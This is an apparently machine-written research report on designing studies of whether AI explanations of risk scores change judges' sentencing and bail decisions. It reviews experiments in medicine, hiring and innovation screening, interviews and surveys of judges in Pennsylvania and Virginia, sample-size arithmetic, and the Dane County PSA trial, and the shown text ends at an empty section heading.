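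*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) simulated the work of court staff who check whether a claim meets the legal requirements for a ruling against someone who has not responded to it. Participants with little experience of the task each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. One group saw an AI's recommendations with citations to the case file, and the other group saw neither. Citations are a promising way to support a recommendation because readers can check them against the documents, but the experiment could not isolate their effect because they always appeared with the recommendations. When time ran out, the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so a slow but careful participant could unintentionally approve a defective claim.

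In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an online study of parole decisions, the researchers wrote the AI's recommendations and explanations themselves. This let them control the degree and direction of bias in each recommendation, which they could not have done with COMPAS. They acknowledge that it limits what can be concluded about real tools, particularly about how persuasive they would be. In a study with judges, a researcher could use a simple points system like the one in the warehouse thief example. She could control it completely, and its explanations would still be genuine.

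### What an experiment on explanations would have to add

An experiment on explanations should show every judge the same score and the same case file, and the file should include every fact that the explanation mentions. A judge who saw the feature attribution would then learn how the tool had used the thief's job, convictions and revoked probation, but would learn nothing new about him.

The researcher could also vary the defendant's social class, as Skeem and colleagues did, to test whether the explanation changes how judges treat poor defendants. After sentencing, she would ask judges to rate the defendant's blameworthiness and risk separately. If the explanation made judges harsher on the poor defendant, these ratings could show whether they thought he was more dangerous or more to blame.

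This would take many more decisions than Skeem and colleagues collected. With the score alone, judges jailed the poor man 16.8 percentage points more often than the affluent one. If an explanation halved this gap, a study with one case per judge would need about 4,350 judges to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Each judge would therefore have to decide several cases about different people, with each person's social class assigned at random.

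The researcher should also ask judges for the length of any prison term, which none of these experiments did, and include some scores that judges will find surprising.

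## What experiments in other professions add

Researchers have studied AI advice that comes with an explanation more often, and more recently, in medicine, hiring, lending and proposal screening than in court. Some participants in these studies were trained in the task, unlike the online workers who predicted rearrest. In three of the main experiments, a large language model also wrote the explanation, so the results apply more directly to a written rationale for the recommendation about the warehouse thief than to a list of points.

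An average effect across such experiments would be hard to interpret, because an explanation can help when the advice is right and do harm when the advice is wrong. Berger and colleagues pooled experimental conditions that added explanations or similar help and found no clear overall pattern. Experiments that separate cases of right and wrong advice are more useful.

### Medical students choosing a drug

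Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 students in their clinical years at a Chinese medical school. Each student read 15 cases from a bank of exam questions, and each case listed five possible drugs, one of them correct. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. About half also saw the medical reasoning behind the advice.

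Accuracy in this experiment means the share of points that a student finally put on the correct drug.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (73% of cases) | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong (27% of cases) | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |
| All cases | 67.9% | 71.2% | +3.3 points |

The net gain is the sum of the two effects, each weighted by how often its situation arose: 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points.

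A student who put all 100 points on the AI's drug every time would have averaged 73 per cent, better than either group. The AI was more accurate than the students, who got 61.7 per cent of questions right in a test beforehand, so copying it more raised their average. The explanations led students to copy the AI more but didn't help them notice its mistakes.

Khanna and colleagues also worked out how accurate the AI would have to be for a perfectly rational person to change her answers as much as the students did. When the AI was right, students with explanations behaved as if it were 88.2 per cent accurate, which is 15.2 points above its true accuracy. Students without explanations behaved as if it were 83.9 per cent accurate, so the explanations account for only about four of the 15 points.

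The researchers attribute the results to persuasion, since a language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong drug. Some of the gain may instead have come from what the explanations taught the students. One explanation listed the recommended levels for several blood fats, which a student might not have known. The feature attribution for the thief teaches nothing comparable about sentencing, so it might bring a smaller gain.

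The effect sizes are also less certain than the table suggests. *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, another version of the paper, reports effects of +4.3 and −4.6 points for the same number of students and decisions. Those figures would give a net gain of about 1.9 points, but that version reports 3.2.

Whether explanations help depends on what people would have decided alone. When students had first favoured the correct drug, explanations barely changed their accuracy if the AI agreed (96.2 per cent without them and 96.8 with them), but lowered it from 35.7 to 21.3 per cent if the AI was wrong. When students had first favoured a wrong drug and the AI was right, explanations raised accuracy from 74.6 to 88.4 per cent. A rough reconstruction from the published averages suggests that explanations lowered accuracy by about two percentage points overall in cases where students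 had first favoured the correct drug, and raised it by about eight in the others. An experienced judge who is usually right about a defendant's risk may therefore benefit less from an explanation than a new judge, or even become less accurate.

Some students saw percentages for the AI's two most likely drugs instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered these students' performance by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 for students who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty increased the harm, but the 3.5-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be due to chance. The students who saw percentages also did better without explanations, so their performance had more room to drop. Even with explanations, they put 11.6 per cent of their points on the correct drug when the AI was wrong, compared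 with 7.3 per cent for students who saw a single recommendation with an explanation.

### The gain from a less accurate tool

If explanations had the same two effects with a tool that was right in a proportion *a* of cases, the net gain in percentage points would be

$$6.3a - 4.9(1 - a) = 11.2a - 4.9$$

| How often the tool is right | Net gain from explanations |
|---|---|
| 90% | +5.2 points |
| 73% | +3.3 points |
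| 65% | +2.4 points |
| 50% | +0.7 points |
| 44% | about 0 |
| 40% | −0.4 points |

The gain falls by more than a quarter when accuracy drops from the medical AI's level to 65 per cent, roughly COMPAS's accuracy in Dressel and Farid's study. The calculation assumes that people respond to an inaccurate tool as they do to an accurate one, but people who know a tool is often wrong might discount its explanations too.

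The break-even point of 44 per cent applies only to this experiment, in which a random guess among five drugs is right 20 per cent of the time. A random guess between custody and probation would be right half the time. Suppose an explanation makes judges follow a tool that chooses between these two sentences six percentage points more often, whether the tool is right or wrong. If *a* is the proportion of cases the tool gets right, correct decisions change by 6*a* − 6(1 − *a*) percentage points, which is 1.8 for a tool that is right 65 per cent of the time and zero for one that is right half the time.

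### Knowledge the tool does not have

The judge in the warehouse case may have information that the tool lacks, such as the fact that the thief was in hospital when he missed his probation appointments. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied this situation with 752 online participants. About six in ten reported some hiring experience, but the researchers did not recruit them as professionals.

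Participants decided whether to hire invented candidates, each with ratings from 1 to 5. In the first 20 rounds, they and the AI saw ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a personality rating, supposedly gained from meeting the candidate. The formula that determined the correct answer gave personality the most weight, and the researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating. In every round, participants decided alone before they saw the AI's recommendation. One group saw no reasoning, a second saw one paragraph of reasoning and a third saw three lines of argument.

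With the extra rating, participants agreed with the AI in 77.3 per cent of their final decisions when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 per cent when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7 per cent when they saw the longer version. In the second half, they gained 18.2 percentage points in accuracy without reasoning, 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the longer one.

"Crowds out" is a strong term for this result, since even people who saw the longest reasoning kept more than four fifths of the gain. Part of the shortfall may also come from the first half, where seeing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate and so left them less room to improve. They were more accurate because they were right to rely on an AI that had the same information and used it better. Still, agreement in the second half rose by four points even though participants knew exactly what the AI was missing.

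A judge's private knowledge is harder to use than a personality rating. The thief's letter from the hospital has no number attached, and nobody has trained the judge on past cases that show how much it should count. She may give it too little weight next to an exact "+3" for revoked probation. Or she may find a letter about a real man's illness far more compelling than a rating, and then the explanation would have little effect on how she uses the letter.

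An explanation could also help by showing a judge what the tool has left out. The hiring experiment could not test this because its participants already knew what their tool left out.

To find out which effect is larger, a researcher could include the letter in a random half of the files. Suppose the letter lowers the share of judges choosing custody from 70 to 50 per cent when they see the recommendation alone, but only from 70 to 58 per cent when they also see the explanation. The explanation would then have reduced the letter's effect from 20 percentage points to 12.

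### Written reasons for saying no

Unlike the hiring task, reviewing new ideas has no formula for the right answer, which makes it closer to sentencing. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises. Their 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a health competition. Of these, 72 were staff, reviewers or others connected with MIT Solve, and 156 were students or recent graduates.

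An entry had to pass five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether a prototype existed, and two were subjective, such as whether the entry was good enough to be worth a reviewer's time. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI, GPT-4's verdict on each criterion, or the verdicts with a written rationale. The rationales were plausible arguments that the model generated along with its verdicts, not descriptions of how it had reached them.

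| Evaluators' agreement with the AI | No AI shown | Verdict alone | Verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI passed an entry | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| When the AI rejected an entry | 38% | about 60% | 65% |

Most of the AI's influence came from the verdict alone. Adding a rationale raised agreement with rejections by about five points but did not raise agreement with passes. Evaluators followed rejections based on opinion 12 percentage points more often when the AI gave a rationale, but the rationale made no significant difference for rejections based on fact. The pattern was similar among experts and non-experts.

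This extra agreement did not improve the decisions. A conference paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that evaluators with AI did better than those without it, but that rationales did not improve results further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the paper, which found that rationales led evaluators to reject substantially more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced. Wright does not say how many more, and calls all 228 evaluators experienced, although most were students or recent graduates.

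Lane and colleagues also tracked evaluators' mouse clicks. Evaluators who clicked more when the AI rejected an entry on factual grounds were more likely to override the AI, particularly when they had a rationale. They may have found mistakes by looking more closely, but it is equally possible that they already disagreed and were looking for support.

Whether a sentence is severe enough is a matter of judgement, as the quality of an entry was for these evaluators. If judges respond as the evaluators did, a written rationale will influence them most on severity, where nobody can show that it is wrong, and least on factual questions, such as whether a defendant has one earlier conviction or two. A study should therefore include both kinds of question. It should also report results for custody recommendations separately from those for probation, because an average could hide the effect if rationales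 make judges harsher but never more lenient.

### Preferring not to know

All three experiments showed the explanation to everyone in the relevant group, but in practice people can often ignore it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers, using real loans of $10,000 each and an AI's predictions of who would default. According to his registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), participants decided whether a lender should approve two loans or only one. Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* reports a sample of 2,512 people, recruited online.

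Some explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white. Participants who learned this were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have earned the lender more. An explanation can therefore change a decision by revealing something people object to, and a study that scored only repayment would count such overrides as errors.

When participants' own bonuses depended on repayment, they still sought the predictions but avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were presented as purely financial or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden. Participants most likely avoided the explanations because they did not want to learn something that would make the profitable choice uncomfortable, which Chan calls wilful ignorance.

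In a second experiment, people neglected explanations less deliberately. They undervalued explanations that complemented their private knowledge and would have made their decisions more accurate. This result is more hopeful than Chen and colleagues' because it means that explanations can help people combine their own knowledge with a prediction. It also means that explanations may be useful even if people rarely open them.

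Judges aren't paid according to whether defendants reoffend, but a judge who faces re-election, or whose court has too few jail places, may also prefer a recommendation that she doesn't have to examine. A researcher could show the explanation automatically in one arm of an experiment and put it behind a button in another. If the explanation improved decisions in the first arm but hardly any judges opened it in the second, the court would need to display it by default.

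### Which results carry over to judges

How far any of this applies to judges depends on five features of their work.

The medical results apply best to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether the tool counted the right number of convictions. The study of evaluators is a closer comparison for choosing a sentence, although the standard it used was also only a panel's opinion.

**Feedback on errors.** Chen and colleagues gave participants no feedback between rounds, which resembles sentencing. Judges can learn whether the defendants they release reoffend, but not whether those they jail would have, the same selective labels problem that limits researchers. A judge could therefore come to distrust explanations that favour leniency and never discover that some of those favouring custody were wrong. None of these experiments reproduced that pattern, but a simulated study could do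 so by revealing outcomes only for the defendants a judge releases.

The medical students earned more for accurate answers, and their accuracy also raised a donation to patients. The hiring participants earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Explanations still increased the students' reliance on wrong advice, so rewarding accuracy does not prevent this effect. Judges have no such reward, but they can face public consequences for a mistake. Following a recommendation that comes with written reasons may protect them from blame, which would strengthen the effect.

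Evaluators who rejected an entry only had to select the criterion it had failed. A judge has to give reasons for a sentence in her own words, which could make her check a rationale before she borrows from it. A researcher could require written reasons from a random half of the judges who see the tool's explanation and a random half of those who don't, then test whether the requirement reduces the effect of a misleading rationale.

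**Time per case.** The evaluators had two and a half minutes for each entry, and a rationale for a single criterion ran to around 200 words. Reading one at a typical 240 words a minute takes 50 seconds, a third of the time available. Evaluators with rationales spent no longer on each decision than those without, so any time they spent reading rationales left less for the entry. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found a similar trade-off using eye tracking. Explanations drew users' attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to be checking, but did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were.

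A judge who reads the pre-sentence report the evening before a hearing has time to read both the explanation and the file, so she may defer less than the evaluators did. A judge with a few minutes between hearings is in much the same position as the evaluators. Researchers can test this by giving some judges three minutes per case and others fifteen, and recording whether those with more time return to the file after reading the explanation.

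## Collecting feedback from judges and checking actual use

In most experiments so far, researchers showed participants the explanation, but a judge in a courthouse may not know that one exists. Researchers should therefore find out how judges use the tool they already have before testing whether explaining it improves their sentencing. They can ask the judges and the people who work with them, then check the answers against court records.

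### A tool that judges could not find

Pennsylvania introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020, ten years after the legislature ordered one. It adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, for a total between 0 and 18. Judges never see the total. Instead, the sentencing guideline form shows "Additional Information" if the total is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a pre-sentence report, which was supposed to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison.

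For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, three probation officers and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission. These add up to 22, but the abstract gives a total of 23. The median interview with a judge lasted 50 minutes. Only two judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report.

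Pruss attributes this mainly to how the courts and the commission worked, and less to distrust of algorithms. Judges already had habits about ordering reports, and these habits varied by county. Some judges ordered a report after every trial, while others almost never did. In the two most populous counties, the reports mostly contained information a judge could learn by talking to the defendant.

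The commission had also removed much of the information judges might have used. After more than 100 mostly hostile public submissions, it dropped the risk score and a chart comparing the defendant with other people, leaving one label for both low and high risk. A judge told Pruss that the label might raise concern about how dangerous the defendant was, which would be wrong for anyone the tool had rated as low risk.

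Finally, little information about the tool reached judges. The commission's staff said the pandemic had derailed their training campaign. Several judges asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form, and one, who didn't believe the county used such a tool, phoned a supervising judge during the interview. All but two judges had some misconception about the tool, such as that it showed them risk scores.

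A better explanation could not have helped judges who never found the label. Over half of them wanted different information at sentencing, such as how various sentences affect reoffending, what help the defendant needs, or whether the risk is high, moderate or low. One wish, "Show me the math," was for an explanation in the sense this report uses.

Pruss discloses that she campaigns against this kind of technology, and she uses her findings to argue for abolishing risk tools. That could have influenced how she read the interviews, but the commission's own figures also show no change in how often judges ordered reports. The exact level of use is much less certain. Even if the 15 judges had been a random sample, finding two regular users among them would be compatible with anything from about 2 to 40 per cent of judges statewide. Pruss stopped recruiting when the interviews produced nothing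 new (saturation), which is a sensible rule for collecting judges' reasons but does not make the estimate of use more precise.

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a paper on bail, describes consistent evidence of "organizational decoupling" in courts. This is a gap between an organisation's official procedures and what its staff do.

### Whom to ask, and how

Probation officers who write pre-sentence reports know how facts get into the tool and which entries are unreliable. They also see problems that judges may overlook. One officer Pruss interviewed had feared "a flood of cases" if judges followed the label, because their department had no spare staff to write the reports. A report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail. In one county, officers also recommend a sentence in the report, so a tool could influence the judge through that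 recommendation even if the judge ignores the score.

Defence lawyers can point out facts that the tool has missed. Prosecutors can say how they would use an explanation in argument. One who wanted custody for the warehouse thief, for example, could cite "Revoked probation: +3". Both groups also negotiate guilty pleas, and if a score changes the terms of a plea, it can affect the sentence before the judge opens the file. Researchers who interview only judges will miss this. The American Judges Association's *What Do Attorneys Think About Risk Assessment Tools?* (2020) is a qualitative study of how these lawyers use risk information in sentencing hearings and plea negotiations.

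People affected by sentencing can help researchers improve their interview questions. Pruss paid two members of a community organisation, one of whom had been imprisoned, to help plan her interviews. One worried that the tool would lead judges to ignore defendants' personal circumstances. About half the judges later raised a similar concern. Pruss had added questions to draw out their concerns, though, so some may not have raised it unprompted.

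Interviews can uncover a problem that nobody expected, such as a label that judges cannot find, but 15 interviews are too few to show how common it is. A survey can show this if the researcher already knows what to ask and enough judges reply.

Observation can reveal behaviour that few people would admit in a questionnaire. *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, by the sociologists Brayne and Christin, draws on fieldwork in a police department and a criminal court. According to Pruss's summary of this research, police officers and legal professionals dragged their feet or spoiled the data when they felt that a tool threatened their discretion or let managers monitor them. But an observer in the courtroom can't see what a judge reads in her office the evening before.

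An expert panel is most useful for reviewing a draft explanation. The researcher could ask two judges, a probation officer, a defence lawyer and a prosecutor to read the same ten reports. Before the group meets, each should write down what the explanation means, what is missing and any legal objection, because in discussion the others may defer to the most senior judge. In the warehouse thief's case, the probation officer might notice that the tool counts a revocation for a missed appointment the same as one for a new crime. The defence lawyer might ask about the hospital letter, and a judge might object that the tool adds points for youth although she is supposed to treat youth as a reason for leniency.

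The researcher can correct these problems before she recruits hundreds of judges. But the panel can't tell her whether the corrected explanation will improve sentencing, because its members have plenty of time, know that she wants criticism, and are assessing a document instead of sentencing a defendant. Even if all five approve of the explanation, it may lead their colleagues to defer to bad advice.

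### Reaching judges who don't care about the tool

Pruss approached 86 judges by email, post and phone, and through referrals from judges she had already interviewed. She tried to vary their counties, politics and attitudes to risk tools, but thinks the judges she interviewed still knew more about the tool than most. Some of those she approached declined because they knew nothing about it, and a study of actual use needs to record that.

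Inviting these judges to discuss "how you use pre-sentence information" would put off fewer of them than inviting them to discuss a risk tool. The researcher should start from a complete list of judges and invite a random sample from each kind of court. If she also uses referrals, she can ask each judge to suggest a colleague who is likely to disagree with them. Judges who decline an interview may still answer one question, such as where the tool's recommendation appears on the form. Their answers would show whether the judges who agreed to an interview were unusually well informed.

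### What judges in Virginia knew and wanted

Virginia's nonviolent risk assessment, in use statewide since 2002, gives judges a clearer recommendation than Pennsylvania's tool does. Between November 2017 and January 2018, Monahan, Metz and Garrett mailed an anonymous survey to all 161 of Virginia's circuit court judges, who hear the state's felony cases. *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing* is based on the 85 replies, and *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) compares them with court records.

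Eight in ten judges said sentences for drug and property offences should depend partly on the risk of another crime, and eight in ten said they were familiar or very familiar with the tool. About half said they always or almost always considered its result, and another third usually did. One judge reported paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." About half said they relied equally on the tool and their own experience, while a third relied mainly on experience.

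Judges' claims to be familiar with a tool need checking. Metz, Monahan and colleagues (2019), in *Risk and Resources*, interviewed judges in Virginia and found that some knew nothing about how the tool worked or what evidence supported it. These judges may have been among the fifth who did not claim to be familiar with it, but we can't tell from the survey because judges rated their own knowledge. A single factual question, such as what the tool predicts, would have helped.

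Above all, the judges wanted more local alternatives to jail, such as outpatient drug treatment. Seven in ten rated the existing options as less than adequate, and three quarters said that having more would change their sentencing. One reported a thirteen-week wait for a first appointment with the local mental health service. Garrett and Monahan found a substantial correlation between a district's treatment resources and its use of sentences without jail. Districts with more treatment may differ in other ways, but the correlation supports what the judges said. An explanation that convinces a judge that a defendant is low risk will change little if her county has no programme for him.

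The survey also asked about a possible rule that judges must give a written reason when they refuse an alternative sentence to a low-risk defendant. Six in ten judges thought the rule would lead to more alternative sentences, but only a third were in favour of it. So at least a quarter of the judges expected the rule to work but opposed it. Some objected to the extra work, which one judge estimated at three to ten minutes per sentencing. Researchers should therefore ask separately what judges would like and what would change their decisions.

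The court records show that in the 2016 fiscal year, 42.2 per cent of defendants whom the tool rated as low risk received an alternative sentence, and the rate for individual judges ranged from 7 to 85 per cent. These figures are consistent with the survey, since a judge can consider a recommendation and reject it. But because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not check whether the judges who said they used the tool were the ones who followed its recommendations. An independent body could link each judge's answers to her sentencing decisions without identifying her to the researchers or the court, though some judges might then be less candid.

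### What judges say and what they describe

The eight judges in the think-aloud study by Yacoby and colleagues already used the PSA in bail cases, and they gave conflicting accounts of how. One claimed never to look at its recommendations but also said that some of them seemed "very off", which suggests that the judge had looked at some.

Another judge relied mostly on the facts of the case and less on the scores. This judge later described accepting recommendations at either end of the scale and going back to the individual risk factors only for those in the middle. A third judge called the risk factors the most important part of the report, but would "tend to default" to a recommendation close to their own view, for the sake of consistency. A fourth had been asked to follow the recommendations during a pilot programme, although the tool's developer says judges do not have to.

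These judges may have been sincere, because "I mostly rely on the facts" can be true of difficult cases even if it is false of easy ones. But a judge who defers whenever the advice is extreme would have answered "no" to a survey asking whether they relied on the scores. Such a judge would also have little reason to open an explanation in those cases, so a mistake there could easily go unnoticed.

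Judges may also see themselves as exceptions. In Pennsylvania, nine of the 15 judges told Pruss that judges don't like being told what to do, but did not include themselves. Seven thought they sentenced better than other judges.

Questions about particular cases make it harder for judges to give a flattering general answer. Pruss's interview guide includes questions about an example from the past week, a case in which the tool changed the sentence, and another in which it had no effect. Covering both outcomes avoids implying that either answer is the right one. With the judge's permission, a researcher could compare her account with the case file.

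Interviews are most useful when they reveal a specific misunderstanding. One judge in the bail study thought the PSA had made a mistake because it gave a young man with no criminal history a score of 2 for new criminal activity. Yacoby and colleagues think the extra point probably came from his age. A feature attribution would have shown the judge where the extra point came from, and researchers could now test whether other judges have the same misunderstanding.

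### Coding the answers

Researchers usually analyse interviews by coding them, which means labelling each passage according to what it says. Another team can reach the same result only if the labels have precise definitions. For the judges above, the researcher could use three:

- an opinion of the tool ("it is not valid for domestic violence cases");
- a general habit ("I mostly rely on the facts");
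- an action in a described case or type of case ("if it recommends a one, I go with it").

She should apply these labels to passages rather than to judges. If a judge makes two contradictory statements, a single label would force her to choose between them and would hide the contradiction, which is part of the finding.

Two people should then code the same transcripts separately. The percentage of passages on which they agree can be misleading, because most passages will not contain any particular theme. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

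$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 passages as describing deference, with five passages in common. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither marked, so p_o is 0.90. By chance, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is poor for such an important label. The coders should discuss the passages they disagreed on, rewrite the definition and test it on new transcripts.

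Pruss coded her interviews alone, so nobody knows how often a second coder would have labelled the passages the same way. She published her interview guide and list of codes, so another team could repeat her study. She also asked participants to check her interpretations and compared the interviews with public documents and visits to two courthouses.

### Strong interest, little use

People also misjudge what they will do with a tool they have not used. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders new software that predicted the sentence a client would receive. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure whether it affected sentences.

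Abrams and colleagues used extensive interviews and a quiz on predicting sentences to find out why. The lawyers were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the software would help enough to be worth it. Some distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had, even where its predictions were better than their own. The software's design also raised ethical questions that could make lawyers trust and use it less.

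These were defence lawyers, who work for one side, and the software predicted sentences, not reoffending. Judges might respond differently, particularly if every file includes a score, so that they don't have to open a program. The second reason probably applies to judges too, since they also know things that are not in the tool's data. An explanation might reassure them by showing which facts the tool used, or confirm their doubts by showing how few it used. Either way, if a judge says in an interview that she would welcome an explanation, that is weak evidence that she will read it.

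### Records to collect before a trial

A few months of records can show whether judges use an explanation enough to justify running an experiment. The researcher needs three records for every eligible case.

| Record | What to note | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | When the score and explanation reached the judge's file, and whether this was before she decided | Whether she knew they were there |
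| Opened | Whether the judge opened the explanation herself, or a clerk did | Whether she read or understood it |
| Cited in reasons | Whether she mentioned the score, the explanation or a fact that it listed | Whether it influenced her |

The list should start from all eligible cases, not just those with a report the court can find. In Virginia, more than 1,000 of the 8,443 eligible cases in Garrett and Monahan's data had no risk assessment on record, either because nobody had completed the form or because the sentencing commission never received it. According to the published counts, 39.7 per cent of these defendants received an alternative sentence, compared with 32 per cent of those with a form. The cases without a form were evidently atypical, so leaving them out would distort the results.

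Researchers need to read judges' citations as well as count them. Kentucky required judges to give written reasons when they imposed cash bail on defendants the PSA rated as low or moderate risk. Some judges wrote only "flight risk" or "danger", which a tally of completed forms would have counted as reasons.

In some places, such as Pennsylvania, the tool's output is a short label on a form that judges receive anyway, so a log of opened files can't show whether a judge noticed it. On a few randomly chosen days, a researcher could ask judges right after a hearing what the tool had recommended. The court's management should not see these answers or any computer logs, since judges who feel watched may open every explanation without reading it.

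A trial needs many more judges if few of them open the explanation. Suppose an explanation raises correct decisions from 50 to 60 per cent among judges who open it and does nothing for the rest. With one decision per judge, the trial needs about 384 judges in each arm if everyone opens it. If half do, the average gain falls to five percentage points and each arm needs about 1,560. If only one in ten does, the gain is one point and each arm needs about 39,000, far more than a researcher could recruit. It would be better to find out first why most judges don't open the explanation.

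## Field studies in working courts

Once researchers have confirmed from records that judges open an explanation, they can test whether it changes the sentences judges impose in real cases. Unlike the defendants in a vignette, those in a working court are real people who never agreed to take part, so the choice of what to randomise affects fairness to them as well as the statistical analysis.

### Cases, judges or courts

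Researchers can randomise cases, so that a judge sees the explanation for some defendants but not others. They can instead randomise judges, so that each judge either always or never sees it, or they can randomise whole courts.

Randomising cases requires the least data. To detect a change in the custody rate from 40 to 45 per cent, with the same power and significance level as before, she needs about 1,529 cases per arm. If she randomises judges who each decide 200 cases, and the within-judge correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. She then needs 84 judges per arm, or 168 in total, more than the 161 circuit court judges whom researchers surveyed in Virginia. The table's figure for courts assumes five such judges per court and a correlation of 0.03 between cases in the same court.

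| What the researcher randomises | Total needed | Spillover | Fairness to defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,058 cases | A judge remembers what earlier explanations taught her | Two defendants before the same judge on the same day get different treatment |
| Judges | 168 judges | Colleagues and lawyers may pass on what they learn | Treatment depends on the judge, as sentences already do |
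| Courts | 96 courts | Small, unless lawyers work in several courts | Everyone in one court gets the same treatment, but neighbouring courts differ |

Spillover between cases is a bigger problem in trials of explanations than in trials of scores. A judge learns little about the next defendant from one defendant's score, but she learns how the tool works from an explanation and may use that knowledge in cases where no explanation is shown. Randomising cases therefore suits a trial of scores better than a trial of explanations.

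### The trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report interim results from a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without a deposit. The judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation in a random half of cases. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, around 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, a single judge decided all of them, so the results cannot be used to compare judges.

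Earlier evidence on the PSA was contradictory. *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues) summarises four before-and-after studies. Two found that release without a deposit rose, by 20 percentage points in one and 11 in the other, with no change in missed hearings or new crime. A third found that missed hearings and new crime fell, while a fourth found a temporary rise in release and a lasting rise in missed hearings. At least three of these studies evaluated packages of reforms, so they cannot separate the PSA's effect from that of the other reforms.

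Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the Dane County trial the first field trial of AI risk assessments and judicial decisions. An earlier trial, which Ben-Michael and colleagues describe as the first randomised trial in the legal field, tested a simpler tool. The trial raised the share of defendants released without a deposit from 14 to 60 per cent, but it combined the tool with phone reminders, so nobody knows how much of the rise was due to the tool.

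In Dane County, the judge departed from the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases, mostly to be more lenient. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval roughly 2 to 10). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, which makes the tool sound more influential than it was, because the judge agreed with the PSA nearly as often without seeing its recommendation. If the judge would otherwise have disagreed with the PSA in about a third of cases, showing the recommendation changed roughly one in six of those decisions.

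The recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, either overall or among men, women, white or non-white defendants. It could still have raised or lowered accuracy by a few percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise, but if the judge chose a signature bond in about three quarters of cases, a simple comparison of this size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

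### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

The researchers used random assignment to measure accuracy despite selective labels. Apart from chance differences, both groups contain the same proportion of people who would stay out of trouble if released.

The method can also test explanations. In the earlier invented example with two groups of 100 defendants, judges who saw only the score freed 50 people, of whom 10 reoffended. Judges who also saw an explanation freed 30, of whom 4 reoffended.

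1. The number of people wrongly freed fell from 10 to 4, which is six fewer mistakes.
2. The number of people rightly freed fell from 40 to 26.
3. Both groups contain equally many people who would not reoffend, so the 14 who are missing from those rightly freed must be in jail. That is 14 more mistakes.
4. Judges with the explanation therefore made 14 − 6 = 8 more mistakes.

This matches the fall in correct decisions from 70 to 62 in that example, and it uses only numbers that a real researcher could observe. The researcher still cannot tell how many mistakes either group made in total.

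The two kinds of mistake need not count equally. Let *w* be the harm of wrongly jailing someone, compared with a harm of 1 for wrongly freeing someone. The change in total harm is

$$\Delta R = (FN_1 - FN_0) - w\,(TN_1 - TN_0)$$

where FN is the number wrongly freed, TN is the number rightly freed, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for judges with and without the explanation. Here that gives −6 + 14*w*. The explanation does net harm if *w* is above 6/14, or about 0.43, and net good if it is below. The data cannot settle which value is right.

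The method also requires that the tool affect a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. An explanation could easily break this condition. A defendant who hears the judge read out that missed appointments raised his score may take more care to keep them, whatever sentence he gets. The method also requires that one case not affect decisions in another, which is why Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests. It defines a mistake purely by what the person would do if released, which suits bail better than sentencing.

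### The judge against the tool alone

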